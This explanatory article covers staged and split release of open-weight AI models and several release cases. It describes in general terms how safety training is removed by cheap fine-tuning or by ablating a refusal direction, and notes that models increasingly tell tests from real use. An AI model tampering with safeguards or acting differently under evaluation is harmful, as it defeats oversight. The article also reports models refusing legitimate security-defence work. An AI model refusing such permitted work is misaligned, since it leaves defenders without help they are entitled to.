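# Staged and Split Release of Open-Weight AI Models

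## What it means to release a model in stages or in part

An open-weight AI model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Once a developer has put those parameters online, nobody can take them back. Staged release and split deployment are two alternatives to releasing the whole model to everyone at once. In a staged release, the developer widens access in steps and decides before each step whether to continue. In a split deployment, users run some of the model's layers on their own machines, and the developer keeps the rest on its servers.

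Most evidence about staging comes from developers' release decisions, while most evidence about splitting comes from research with other aims, such as protecting users' data or a company's intellectual property.

### A small model as an example

GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, is small enough for a reader to see all its parts. Like most current language models, it is a transformer, a neural network that passes text through a stack of similar layers. Its smallest version runs in a web browser. The teaching tool *Transformer Explainer* (2024) uses it there to let non-experts type a sentence and see the model's predictions for the next word.

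The model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of 768 numbers. These lists then go through twelve layers. Each layer mixes in information from earlier tokens, transforms the result and sends new lists, called activations, to the next layer. After the twelfth layer, the model converts the last token's list into a score for each of about 50,000 possible next tokens. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again, so a reply of a hundred tokens takes a hundred passes through the layers.

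The weights, also called parameters, determine what each layer does to the lists. The smallest GPT-2 has about 124 million of them. Training sets their values, which stay the same whatever the user types, while the activations change with every sentence. At four bytes each, the weights fill a file of about half a gigabyte. Anyone with that file and some freely available code has the whole model. The largest models today have thousands of times as many weights, but they are also stored in files that people can copy.

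Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on new data. It adjusts the existing weights until the model does something new, such as writing in the style of medical notes. Developers use it to make models refuse dangerous requests, and anyone who has the weights can use the same procedure to make them comply again. Removing refusals this way is a form of tampering, which means changing a model's weights or internal workings to remove safeguards or add harmful abilities.

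An API lets users send requests to a model on someone else's servers. If OpenAI offered GPT-2 only through an API, users would send text and get text back, but the weights would stay on OpenAI's servers. OpenAI could check every request before running the model and every reply before sending it.

### What a developer gives up by publishing weights

The most obvious thing a developer loses by releasing a model's weights is the ability to undo a mistake. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases from 2025. In April, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which it served from its own machines. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were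 downloading more than three million times a month when the paper was written.

Taking a download page offline is still a significant barrier to many casual malicious users, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Determined users can look elsewhere for copies, and there are many. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counts 3,471 original models on the sharing site Hugging Face whose makers had stripped out safety training. Other accounts had repackaged each of these 2.4 times on average, so deleting an original leaves those copies available.

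Companies that serve a model through an API often add safeguards outside the model, such as filters meant to catch harmful requests and replies. A developer can publish these filters along with the weights, which helps well-meaning users avoid accidents, but anyone running the model can leave them out.

Safety training is slightly harder to remove because it is part of the weights. Casper and colleagues report that the strongest resistance outside attackers have confirmed lasts around several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning, and that even an attack of thousands of steps might take minutes and cost tens of dollars. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that fine-tuning on common, harmless datasets can also weaken safety training unintentionally.

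Some companies also let customers fine-tune closed models through an API, and Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) note in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that customers can weaken safety training there too. But a company that hosts the fine-tuned model can still monitor its use, keep guardrails around it and revoke access, as Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* points out. Thinking Machines has an interest here, since it sells such a service and also publishes open-weight models.

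Publishing weights also ends central monitoring. People can run an open-weight model on their own computers, on rented cloud machines or through a company that specialises in hosting models. Kapoor and colleagues observe that the developer sees none of this use by default, although it may be able to arrange some monitoring with the specialised hosts. The developer cannot check who its users are, spot a pattern of abuse or close an account. It can publish a corrected version of the model, but it cannot make users install it.

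### What users gain

Much of what the developer loses is what users want. A hospital can run a model on its own computers to process patient records without sending them to another company, and the model keeps working without an internet connection. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* is mostly about the dangers of open-weight models in hacking, but it also lists among their benefits a dependable base that providers cannot change or withdraw. This matters to people who build products on models, because a company can retire a model it offers through an API.

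People who hold a model's weights can customise it further than an API usually allows. They can fine-tune it, even on confidential data, for a minority language, legal drafting or some other specialised task that its developer would never have worked on. Kapoor and colleagues add that the developer of a closed model alone decides what behaviour is acceptable for everyone who uses it, whereas people who hold the weights can set different limits. The same freedom lets someone remove the model's refusals, and it is hard to see how a developer who releases the full weights could allow one without the other.

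Open weights also help independent research. Some work on how models function needs direct access to weights and activations, and other scientists can repeat an experiment only if the model still exists. Safety research benefits too. Thinking Machines credits open weights with the discovery that refusal training is shallow, including the finding that researchers can switch off refusals by removing a single direction from a model's activations. Part of the evidence against relying on safeguards in open-weight models therefore came from research that open weights made possible.

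Kapoor and colleagues point out that researchers who want to trace a model's biases to their source need its training data as well as its weights, and that developers of open-weight models often do not release that data.

### The range between closed and open

Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, described six levels of access to a model: fully closed, gradual or staged, hosted, API, downloadable and fully open. More open levels make outside audits and research easier but risks harder to control. Solaiman treated gating, or choosing who gets access, as a separate decision that a developer can make at several of these levels. A company might gate an API or offer a download only to approved researchers. A gated download can still leak, because approved users can pass the file on.

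The *International AI Safety Report 2026* has a more recent list, which the table below follows. The example in the last row is Solaiman's.

| Level of access | What outsiders can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing directly | Flamingo (Google) |
| Hosted | Use the model through one particular application | Midjourney v7 |
| API | Send requests from their own software | Claude 4 (Anthropic) |
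| API with fine-tuning | Also adapt the model to their needs | GPT-5 (OpenAI) |
| Open-weight | Download and run the model on their own computers | Llama 4 (Meta), DeepSeek R1 |
| Weights, data and code, with restrictions | Also examine how the developer trained the model, under licence conditions | BLOOM (BigScience) |
| Fully open | Use, study and change all of it freely | GPT-J (EleutherAI) |

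The newer list rightly drops staged release. The other levels describe what people can access at a given moment, while a staged release is a way of moving from one level to another. Solaiman put GPT-2 under "gradual", for example, because of how OpenAI first released it, although by 2023 it could equally have counted as downloadable.

Two years later, *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) argued that the debate had focused too much on what developers make available and too little on what people can use. It divides access into resourcing (the hardware and money a model requires), technical usability (how much skill it takes to use) and utility (how well it suits a purpose, for example whether it handles the user's language). The paper estimates that running Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B locally takes at least eight data-centre processors, which cost about $200,000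 excluding the servers. A small model that imitates DeepSeek's R1, by contrast, can run on a personal computer.

This makes it hard to rank releases simply by openness. A free chat application can give access to a closed model to millions of people who could never load a set of weights, including would-be criminals with few technical skills. A huge open-weight model may have far fewer direct users, but they can do whatever they like with it. Tse and colleagues conclude that the misuse risk from the largest open-weight models comes mainly from well-resourced actors. A developer planning a staged release therefore has to consider who can use the model at each stage, as well as which files are public.

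### Spreading a release over time and holding part of it back

A developer can stage a release by spreading access over time, withhold part of the model, or do both. OpenAI staged GPT-2 by publishing four complete versions, from smallest to largest, over nine months. In 2026, the Chinese company Z.AI staged its GLM-5.3 model by type of access, starting with vetted security partners, then opening an API and finally publishing the full weights. Both companies hoped to learn about problems while there was still time to react.

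A developer can release part of a model and withhold the rest, temporarily or permanently. Suppose OpenAI had released the first eight layers of the small GPT-2 and kept the last four private. Users could inspect or alter the eight public layers. A user's computer would run a sentence through those layers and send the resulting activations to OpenAI's server, which would finish the calculation. Users would have most of the model, but it would not work as GPT-2 without the server.

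Casper and colleagues connect staged and partial release by treating partial release as a possible step toward full release. Their paper sorts technical safeguards for open-weight models into five groups: training data, training methods that resist tampering, tests under tampering, staged deployment, and ways of tracing models after release. Under staged deployment, they skip familiar steps such as beta testing, which they think raise no open technical problems specific to open weights, and focus on three less familiar options.

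They discuss split deployment at the greatest length. They ask whether attackers could recover the private layers or train a substitute for them, and whether the constant traffic between user and server would make a split model too slow to compete. They have little direct evidence on either question. Most existing research on splitting tries to fit large models onto small devices or to hide users' inputs from the developer. The privacy research aims to protect users, whereas a developer holding back layers for safety has to treat the user as a possible attacker.

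Hardware locking ties a model to specific secure hardware, so that a copied file is useless on other machines. Casper and colleagues worry that developers with modest means could not afford the equipment. The remaining option is homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on encrypted data without decrypting it. A developer could publish an encrypted model but keep the ability to encrypt inputs to itself, so that every request would still have to pass through its API. The existing systems that Casper and colleagues cite can handle models with tens of millions of parameters, which would rule out even the smallest GPT-2. They expect both methods to suit niche uses at best.

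Casper and colleagues add in a footnote that a model released by any of these three methods is not open-weight in the usual sense, because users cannot run the full model independently. They discuss the methods on the assumption that full release comes later. A developer that meant to keep its private layers forever would need a different argument. It also could not claim all the benefits of openness, because users of a split model cannot work offline and depend on a server that the developer can switch off.

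El Feghali, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks*, argue that withholding any parameters undermines the purpose of an open-weight release. They propose publishing every weight and keeping only a key secret. The key specifies how to rearrange about 5% of the weights, which gives the model abilities that the public form lacks. In one experiment, they trained the rearranged form of a model on Spanish text. It steadily improved at Spanish, while the public form did not improve at all. The method requires training a model from scratch with the key, so it cannot protect existing models. They have tested it on models of 180 million and 650 million parameters, using Spanish, instruction-following and invented biographies as stand-ins for dangerous knowledge.

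## How a staged release is meant to reduce risk

Publishing the weights is the one step in a release that a developer cannot take back, so a staged release puts it last. The fullest recent statement of the idea is *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, which Thinking Machines published in July 2026. The company proposes that at each step a developer choose the most open option the evidence supports, then use what it learns to decide on the next step. The evidence should cover both the model and what the company calls the ecosystem, which includes the people who patch software, catch attacks and study how models fail.

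### From internal tests to full weights

The table shows six possible stages. A developer can skip some of them or change their order. Thinking Machines, for example, lists fine-tuning by vetted defenders before monitored access for the public.

| Stage | What users can do | What the developer learns | What it can still undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal tests | Nothing | What the model can do, including after hostile fine-tuning | Everything |
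| Vetted testers and defenders | Run the model under agreed conditions | Which dangers its own staff missed | Access, but not what testers have already found out |
| Monitored API | Send requests from their own software | What people try to do with the model | Filters, accounts and the whole service, but not replies already sent |
| Fine-tuning API | Also train their own versions, which stay on the developer's servers | How further training changes the model's behaviour | Access to those versions too |
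| White-box access for researchers | Examine and alter weights and activations | Why safeguards fail | Access on its own servers, but not copies it has handed over |
| Full weights | Anything their hardware allows | Little, mostly from public reports | Almost nothing |

Internal tests have to cover modified versions of the model as well as the original, because anyone with the weights can train it further. Sending requests and grading the replies shows only the minimum that the model can do. Tse and colleagues therefore recommend that developers attack their own models before release, by fine-tuning them on harmful data, editing their weights or altering their activations. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* identifies filtering the training data and auditing with this kind of full access as the two most important techniques for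 open-weight releases. Even thorough tests can mislead, because, as Tse and colleagues warn, leading models increasingly distinguish tests from real use.

Vetted outsiders get early access because some of them can fix weaknesses that the model could be used to exploit. Both Thinking Machines and OpenAI (2024), in a comment to a US government agency, compare this stage to responsible disclosure, in which someone who finds a software flaw tells the maker privately and allows time for a fix before making it public. Defenders may also need a less restricted model than the public gets. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders had encountered high refusal rates, and OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes two tiers of access for approved defenders.

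A monitored API lets the developer start to see what both ordinary and unusual users do while the developer can still revoke access or shut the system down, as *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) points out.

A fine-tuning API gives users more control over a model than an ordinary API does. Thinking Machines' customers, for example, choose the training data, the training procedure and the formula that scores the model's mistakes. This control makes the worst possible misuse more severe, but it also helps defenders. The winning team in the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA, fine-tuned a model to find and fix software flaws.

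White-box access means direct access to a model's weights and activations. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, suggest that developers could let credentialed researchers download a model, much as the UK Biobank shares medical data with approved scientists. They also describe a more limited alternative, a sandbox where researchers can experiment with the model but cannot reach the weights directly. A developer can end access by closing the sandbox, but if a downloaded copy leaks, the model becomes public and the developer cannot reverse that. Split deployment could also serve as a stage at around this point in the release.

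### Two ways that waiting could help

Tse and colleagues sort models into three zones. If the risk is broadly acceptable even after malicious fine-tuning, the developer publishes the weights. If the model crosses a red line, such as a dangerous level of help with biological weapons, the developer suspends the release. Tse and colleagues recommend staged release for the yellow zone in between, where the risk is tolerable only with extra precautions.

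Staging could reduce the risk of a yellow-zone model by giving the developer a warning. This works only if problems appear while access is still restricted and the developer detects them and acts on them. Staging could also give everyone else time to prepare, which helps only if defenders use that time. Tse and colleagues define a threshold with this in mind, so that the same model can be too dangerous for a society with weak defences and acceptable once those defences improve. Both benefits shrink if a rival publishes a similar model in the meantime.

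Thinking Machines says it has not yet worked out what evidence should justify moving to the next stage, how uncertainty should affect that decision, what changes should pause progress, or how to measure whether the ecosystem is ready. It plans to publish a more detailed framework. For now, two developers could follow its approach in good faith and release the same model months apart.

### An example with invented numbers

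Suppose, using invented numbers, that releasing a model brings a benefit of 1 and has a 0.1 chance of causing a serious harm of 20. Releasing it immediately has an expected value of 1 − (0.1 × 20) = −1. Never releasing it has a value of 0, which is better.

Now suppose the developer adds a stage that detects 60% of harmful cases, and the developer withholds the weights whenever harm is detected. There is a 0.06 chance that the model is harmful and the developer catches it. That leaves a 0.94 chance that the developer releases the model, including a 0.04 chance that the developer releases it and it does harm. The staged release is worth 0.94 − (0.04 × 20) = 0.14, before subtracting any loss from delay.

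If the stage detects only 50% of harmful cases, the same calculation gives 0.95 − (0.05 × 20) = −0.05, which is much better than immediate release but worse than never releasing. In general, a detection rate of *d* gives −1 + 1.9*d*, because each harmful release that the developer prevents avoids 20 in harm and gives up 1 in benefit. A staged release breaks even with never releasing at a detection rate of just under 53%.

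The margin at 60% is also small. A delay that loses 15% of the model's benefit, perhaps because users have moved to something newer, eliminates it. The calculation does not include false alarms, and holding back one harmless model in ten would subtract another 0.09.

Preparation can make up for poor detection. With a detection rate of 50%, the value rises from −0.05 to 0.2 if defenders use the interval to reduce the harm from 20 to 15. If the detection rate is zero, defenders have to halve the harm to break even.

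Suppose another company has already published an equally capable model, so that most of the harm would happen anyway and this release would add a harm of only 2. Immediate release is then worth 0.8, and a staged release with 60% detection is worth 0.86. Staging loses this advantage if the delay reduces the benefit by a little over 6%.

### Whether developers get a warning and act on it

There is good evidence that some problems appear only in use. OpenAI argued in its 2024 comment that a company cannot predict in a laboratory all the ways people will use or abuse a model. As an example, it described working with Microsoft to detect and disrupt several groups of state-backed hackers who were using GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 through its services. With the weights, those hackers could have run the models on their own machines without any contact with OpenAI.

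So even serious attackers sometimes use a service that they must know could be monitored. The example doesn't give a detection rate, because OpenAI does not know how many groups it missed. The calculation above depends on whether a stage catches 50% or 60% of harmful cases, and a handful of successes can't be used to estimate that rate.

Some problems specific to open weights also do not appear while a model is available only through an API. Tse and colleagues divide potential misusers into ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and actors with resources comparable to a developer's. They worry most about how these groups interact. A professional team can strip a model's safeguards and publish the result, letting ordinary users who could not have removed the safeguards themselves download a dangerous version. Nobody can do this while only the developer has the weights, so the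 developer cannot see how far such a version would spread.

*AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) advises developers to keep weights private until a sufficient period of closed or structured access has passed without substantial risks or harms emerging. This is a sensible minimum, but six months without serious problems on a monitored API mostly shows that the model is safe in that setting. The developer needs its own tampering tests to say much about safety after the weights are released.

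Developers sometimes act on early warnings. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that internal tests could not rule out critical hacking abilities in its forthcoming Astra model. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the company said it would slow development until it had the right safeguards, as OpenAI's published safety framework required. Astra was never an open-weight model, but the case suggests that it helps to write the rule before seeing the test results. A company that delays partway through a release loses customers and attention, while other people would bear most of the harm from continuing, so it is easy for the company to interpret vague criteria in favor of release.

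### Whether defenders use the interval

The best evidence on preparation comes from Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave about 50 partner organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model that is very good at finding security flaws. After a month, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the company and its partners had found more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found two Firefox versions earlier with an older model.

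Volunteers who maintain open-source software have had a much harder time. By late May, Anthropic had reported 530 high- or critical-severity flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to write fixes. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) noted that almost none of the flaws had been patched, found the data odd and criticised Anthropic for refusing to release details.

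Anthropic's update gave three reasons for the low number of known patches. Software makers usually get 90 days before a flaw becomes public, most of the reports were recent, and some fixes are released without an announcement. These are fair points, but they should have mattered less as time passed. On 2 November 2026, Anthropic's dashboard of its reports (Anthropic, 2026) listed 5,087 flaws of all severities in 680 open-source projects. Anthropic knew of patches for 629 of them, or about 12%. Many of the reports were still new, and some may have been false alarms, since 3,225 had gone to maintainers without an outside check. Even so, the backlog was growing faster than people could clear it. In May, Anthropic had another 827 confirmed serious flaws that it had not yet reported.

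Companies that fix their own code work faster than volunteer maintainers. Business customers used another Anthropic model to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. A delay between release stages therefore helps organisations with paid security staff much more than it helps the volunteers whose code those organisations also depend on.

The length of the interval also matters. Anthropic found that a serious flaw took two weeks on average to patch. Z.AI planned to hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for the same length of time, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). A defender who found a serious flaw on the first day would, on average, finish the patch just as the weights came out, and users would still have to install it.

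Preparing for a model's wider release is probably easiest in computer security, because software makers can repair flaws in their products. People's biological vulnerabilities can't be repaired this way. OpenAI's 2024 comment instead suggests screening orders for synthetic DNA and improving public health systems, both of which would take far longer than any stage that developers have announced. The preparation argument is therefore weak for biological risks unless the developer is willing to wait for years.

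Holding weights back can also hurt defenders. An industry letter published by Microsoft (2026) argues that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use, and that open models let many more teams find and fix flaws. Axios reports that when Hugging Face investigated a break-in during the summer of 2026, US models refused to help, so the company used GLM-5.2, whose weights were already public. A vetted-access programme that included Hugging Face would have solved this problem, but smaller organisations are less likely to be included in such programmes.

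### What rivals do in the meantime

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute estimated that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed models in hacking ability, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. It calls this gap preparation time. In the institute's tests, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier on short security tasks, and one released almost seven months earlier on simulated attacks against whole networks. The second result is weaker evidence because it rests on fewer tests.

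Greg Brockman makes the same point about closed models in *The Defender's Window*. In 2026, OpenAI, where Brockman is president, began releasing its models' hacking capabilities only to trusted defenders, and other companies then published open-weight models that were only a few months behind. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* is more optimistic. It estimates that closed models are about six months ahead, expects that lead to last, and argues that it would leave time to prepare even for a dangerous open model.

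These estimates describe how much time a company gains by keeping its best model closed. For a company that plans to publish weights, the relevant question is how soon another company will publish a model with similar abilities. That could be within weeks, and the developer does not control it. Özcan and colleagues cite a case from 2025, when Anthropic warned that its closed model Opus 4 might give dangerous help with weapons of mass destruction, while DeepSeek offered for download a model that scored higher on general benchmarks. General benchmarks do not measure help with weapons, so the two models may not have been equally dangerous, and there was no common standard for checking whether they were.

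Rival releases are a good reason to keep stages short and to reconsider them when a comparable model comes out, but not to skip them for a model that is clearly ahead of everything people can download. Once a rival has caught up, releasing the model adds little risk because its dangerous abilities are already available. Before then, the developer's restraint may be all that keeps those abilities from the public. A developer that publishes early because it expects others to publish soon also makes it more likely that they will.

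### Whether a rehearsal needs guardrails

A fine-tuning API is the closest a developer can get to testing open release without releasing the weights, but there is disagreement about how realistic the test should be. Casper and colleagues argue in a footnote that a developer using such an API as a stage will typically not want to restrict the training data, because the developer can then observe users misusing the model roughly as they would with the weights. They add that malicious users would have little or no reason to disguise harmful training data, a practice developers cannot yet reliably detect on ordinary fine-tuning services.

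Thinking Machines, by contrast, counts guardrails among the reasons hosted fine-tuning is safer than releasing weights. It worries that each expansion of access lets in more people who might misuse the model. It also wants the public stage to reveal misuse that may appear "once controls come off", but such misuse is hard to observe while the controls are on.

Casper and colleagues have the better argument about what developers can learn from a rehearsal. If a filter blocks a dataset of malicious code, the developer learns that somebody tried to train on it, but not how capable the trained model would have been. If the filter misses a disguised version of the dataset, the developer may learn nothing.

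But they are too optimistic about how openly attackers would behave. A developer that removes its filters but continues to monitor can still close accounts and contact the police, so anyone planning a serious crime has a strong reason to hide it. The rehearsal can also cause real harm. If a customer trains a model to break into hospital computers, the data the developer collects does not help that hospital.

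The developer can resolve part of the disagreement by choosing where to put the safeguards. It could accept any training data but verify who its customers are, limit their number and check what their models produce. How far it relaxes its restrictions should depend on the worst harm a single customer could do. For spam or petty fraud, learning how the model behaves in real use may justify some extra harm. For biological weapons, one success could outweigh the benefits of the whole exercise, so only the developer's staff or contracted testers should do unrestricted fine-tuning. Thinking Machines, for example, trained versions of its own Inkling models to comply with harmful requests before it published the models. Testing within this group is less realistic, because testers mostly try the kinds of misuse they have already thought of.

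### Attackers who wait and models that barely improve

One objection to staging is that bad actors can wait. If they expect the weights in a month, they have no need to risk being banned for misusing a monitored API, and the developer will see only the careless ones. The objection is largely right, and it is the main reason not to treat a lack of observed misuse as proof of safety.

Attackers who wait for the weights lose the chance to exploit any flaw that defenders fix during the vetted stage. The developer's own tampering tests are also useful whether or not attackers act during that stage. And attackers cannot be sure the weights will be released if the developer is really prepared to stop. Thinking Machines says that its stages do not automatically end with open weights. Announcing a release date in advance removes much of this uncertainty, so the objection that attackers can simply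 wait is strongest against short, fixed delays during which little gets patched.

Another objection is that most new models are only slightly better than the last, so releasing each one slowly achieves little. This is often true of a single release. Tse and colleagues themselves recommend lighter checks for models well below the frontier. Thinking Machines published Inkling after concluding that it was unlikely to add material risk beyond existing open-weight models, even with its refusals removed.

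Tse and colleagues warn, however, that a series of releases can substantially raise total risk even if each one looks acceptable compared with its predecessor. For example, if ten releases each raise some dangerous ability by 5%, the total increase is 63%, but a developer that compares each model only with the previous one will never see an increase of more than 5%. Tse and colleagues therefore recommend periodically reviewing the cumulative trend. It would also help to compare each model with a fixed reference point, such as the strongest model that was public when defenders last had a chance to catch up.

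A small improvement in test scores can come with a larger change in risk. A model that scores no higher than its predecessor can be cheaper to run, easier to fine-tune or better at using other software, and any of these could let more people cause harm that was already possible. Tse and colleagues want developers to repeat the relevant tests after any material change in a model's training data, architecture, use of tools or method of release. By that standard, moving from an API to open weights calls for new tests even if the model itself has not changed.

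## How developers have staged releases in practice

OpenAI completed the best-known staged release of a language model in 2019, when it released smaller versions of GPT-2 before larger ones. Developers today more often finish one model, test it, and then decide who can have it and when.

### GPT-2 in 2019

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but published only the smallest of its four versions. The largest could write several coherent paragraphs, which was new at the time. OpenAI later said that the model had seemed very useful, but that the company had been unsure whether people would also use it for malicious purposes such as writing phishing emails. The company had also worried about fake news and automated abuse on social media.

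| Date in 2019 | Parameters in the version published | What else OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | Withheld the training data, the training code and the larger versions |
| May | 355 million | Offered the two larger versions to selected research partners |
| 20 August | 774 million | Published a six-month review and a model agreement for sharing unreleased models |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | Published a tool for detecting GPT-2's text |

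Between these dates, OpenAI looked for reports of abuse. It also considered how easily people with different skills could get coherent text out of each version, how much editing the text needed, how soon other groups would publish something similar, and how much demand there was for legitimate uses.

OpenAI's partners supplied some of the evidence that informed its decisions about releasing GPT-2. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of news stories written by the model. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07 out of 10, the next larger version 6.72 and the largest 6.91. The last increase was so small that OpenAI became more inclined to publish the largest version. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies found that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda for their own ideologies. OpenAI built a detector that recognised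 about 95% of the largest version's text, but considered it too unreliable to use on its own.

By November 2019, OpenAI had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but had found no code or instructions for doing so and no cases of misuse. It said in 2024 that seeing no significant misuse had given it the confidence to publish the full model.

OpenAI said in August that it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Later that month Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two recent graduates of Brown University, published their own 1.5-billion-parameter version, which they had trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. Their model was available to download more than two months before OpenAI released the original at that size.

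The episode showed that a company could hold a model back, collect evidence from outsiders and then release it, but not that the delay prevented any harm. Nobody knows what people would have done with the full model in February, and OpenAI could not see what they did with the smaller ones on their own computers. The uneventful months after the Brown graduates' release suggest that a model of this size was not very dangerous in 2019, in which case the staging had little harm to prevent.

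Releasing by size also has a weakness that widening access to a single model avoids. If only the largest version is good enough to be useful to criminals, months of using the smaller ones without incident will not reveal that risk. The Cornell ratings were reassuring because they included the largest version, which OpenAI had shared privately.

In 2020, OpenAI offered GPT-3 only through an API. It said at the time that selling access would help pay for its research and that an API would let it respond to misuse it could not predict. The decision therefore served both a financial purpose and a safety purpose. Later delays in releasing weights are also hard to interpret, because a developer can usually sell access while it keeps the weights private.

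### Five recent cases

The table compares recent cases by what the developer held back, what it tested, and what would have stopped the release. DeepSeek's entry describes a policy, and Claude Mythos Preview is a closed model included for comparison.

| Case | What the developer held back | What it tested | What would have stopped a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss (OpenAI, 2025) | All weights, for about three weeks beyond the planned date | Versions fine-tuned for biological threats and hacking | A "High" danger rating, in practice |
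| Inkling (Thinking Machines, 2026) | All weights, until it had finished its tests | The original model, and versions trained to comply with harmful requests | Material added risk, with no published threshold |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot, 2026) | Weights, for 12 days after launch | Hacking ability, among other things | Unclear |
| DeepSeek's policy (2026) | Weights of any model that fails its conditions | Four risk areas, without the filters on DeepSeek's servers | An inadequate safety margin, or refusal by its ethics committee |
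| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic, 2026) | General access at first, and the weights throughout | Finding and exploiting software flaws | Anthropic could end access at any point |

### gpt-oss and the worst-case test

In its 2024 comment to the US government, OpenAI recommended testing open-weight models for the ways a malicious user could modify them, including by fine-tuning. It followed this recommendation a year later with gpt-oss-120b and a smaller companion model, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2.

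*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI tested the larger model before release by training it to stop refusing requests and then trying to make it as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. For biology, OpenAI collected tasks related to creating biological threats and trained the model on them with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, while giving it access to a web browser. For hacking, OpenAI trained it on capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player breaks into a practice system to find hidden text.

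The fine-tuned gpt-oss models scored below OpenAI's o3, a closed model that OpenAI had already rated below its "High" level of danger in both areas. They were perhaps slightly more capable in biology than other open-weight models, but did not substantially advance what people could already download. Wallace and colleagues say these results contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss.

OpenAI had more computing power and better training methods than most attackers, so the result is a reasonable estimate of what an attacker could have achieved in the summer of 2025. It is less informative about later years, because the weights will still be available when attackers have better training data, cheaper computers and newer models to help them. OpenAI can't make the release decision again to account for these changes.

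Under OpenAI's safety framework, a "High" rating would have come close to ruling out publishing a model's weights. The company required strong safeguards for models with that rating, and users can remove safeguards from an open-weight model.

In July 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, postponed the release of the gpt-oss weights for more safety tests and gave no new date. OpenAI released them to everyone at once on 5 August. It had done its own testing in stages, but it had not monitored public use of gpt-oss through a hosted service before releasing the weights. The case is therefore evidence about what a developer can learn internally, but not about what gradual access would have added.

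### Inkling and comparison with existing models

Thinking Machines also attacked its own model, and it brought in more outsiders. Its internal tests of Inkling and a smaller version, Inkling-Small, had three parts. The first tested the models' knowledge of weapons of mass destruction and hacking, and their ability to use that knowledge in realistic settings. The second covered a broad range of misuse, including cases in which a model operates other software. The third paired harmful requests with similar-looking harmless ones, in 17 languages and in text, images and audio. The harmless requests matter because a model that refuses everything would look very safe if tested only on harmful ones.

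Four outside organisations then received early access:

| Tester | Area |
|---|---|
| Scale AI | General misuse |
| Handshake AI | Vulnerable users, including suicide, eating disorders and child safety |
| FAR.AI | Weapons of mass destruction and hacking |
| Apollo Research | Loss of control, including scheming and sabotage |

Thinking Machines reports that the testers found no abilities that would meaningfully increase real-world risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. Where safeguards were the relevant question, it reports that the testers found none meaningfully weaker than those of existing models. Each of the four organisations tested its own area, so their findings largely do not corroborate one another; Handshake AI, for example, would not have found anything FAR.AI missed about biological weapons.

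The versions of Inkling that Thinking Machines had trained to comply with harmful requests gave no help with hacking or weapons of mass destruction beyond what people could already get from downloadable models. As described, this test was narrower than OpenAI's. Training a model to stop refusing shows what it can already do, but Wallace and colleagues also tried to teach gpt-oss to do dangerous things better, which an attacker with Inkling's weights can attempt too.

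Beyond test scores, Thinking Machines considered whether Inkling's ability to handle images and audio, its suitability for customisation or its accessibility would make existing harmful abilities easier to use.

All these judgements were relative to what was already available, so the approval does not carry over to a more capable successor, as the company recognises. Thinking Machines had not published stop conditions when it released Inkling, so outsiders cannot say what result would have led it to keep the weights private. Its account also does not describe a period of monitored public use between the outside tests and the release. It proposes to release future models much more gradually than it released Inkling.

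### DeepSeek's three tiers

On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek, the Chinese company behind the open-weight R1 model, published a 12-page summary of its policy on systemic risk, meaning the risk of very large-scale harm. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), the central change is that DeepSeek now approves hosted services and downloadable weights separately, so a model approved for its website is not automatically approved for download.

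The Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网) found that DeepSeek had taken the document off its website by 4 December, although users had saved copies (*DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源*, 2026). It is unclear why DeepSeek removed the document or whether the company intends to change it.

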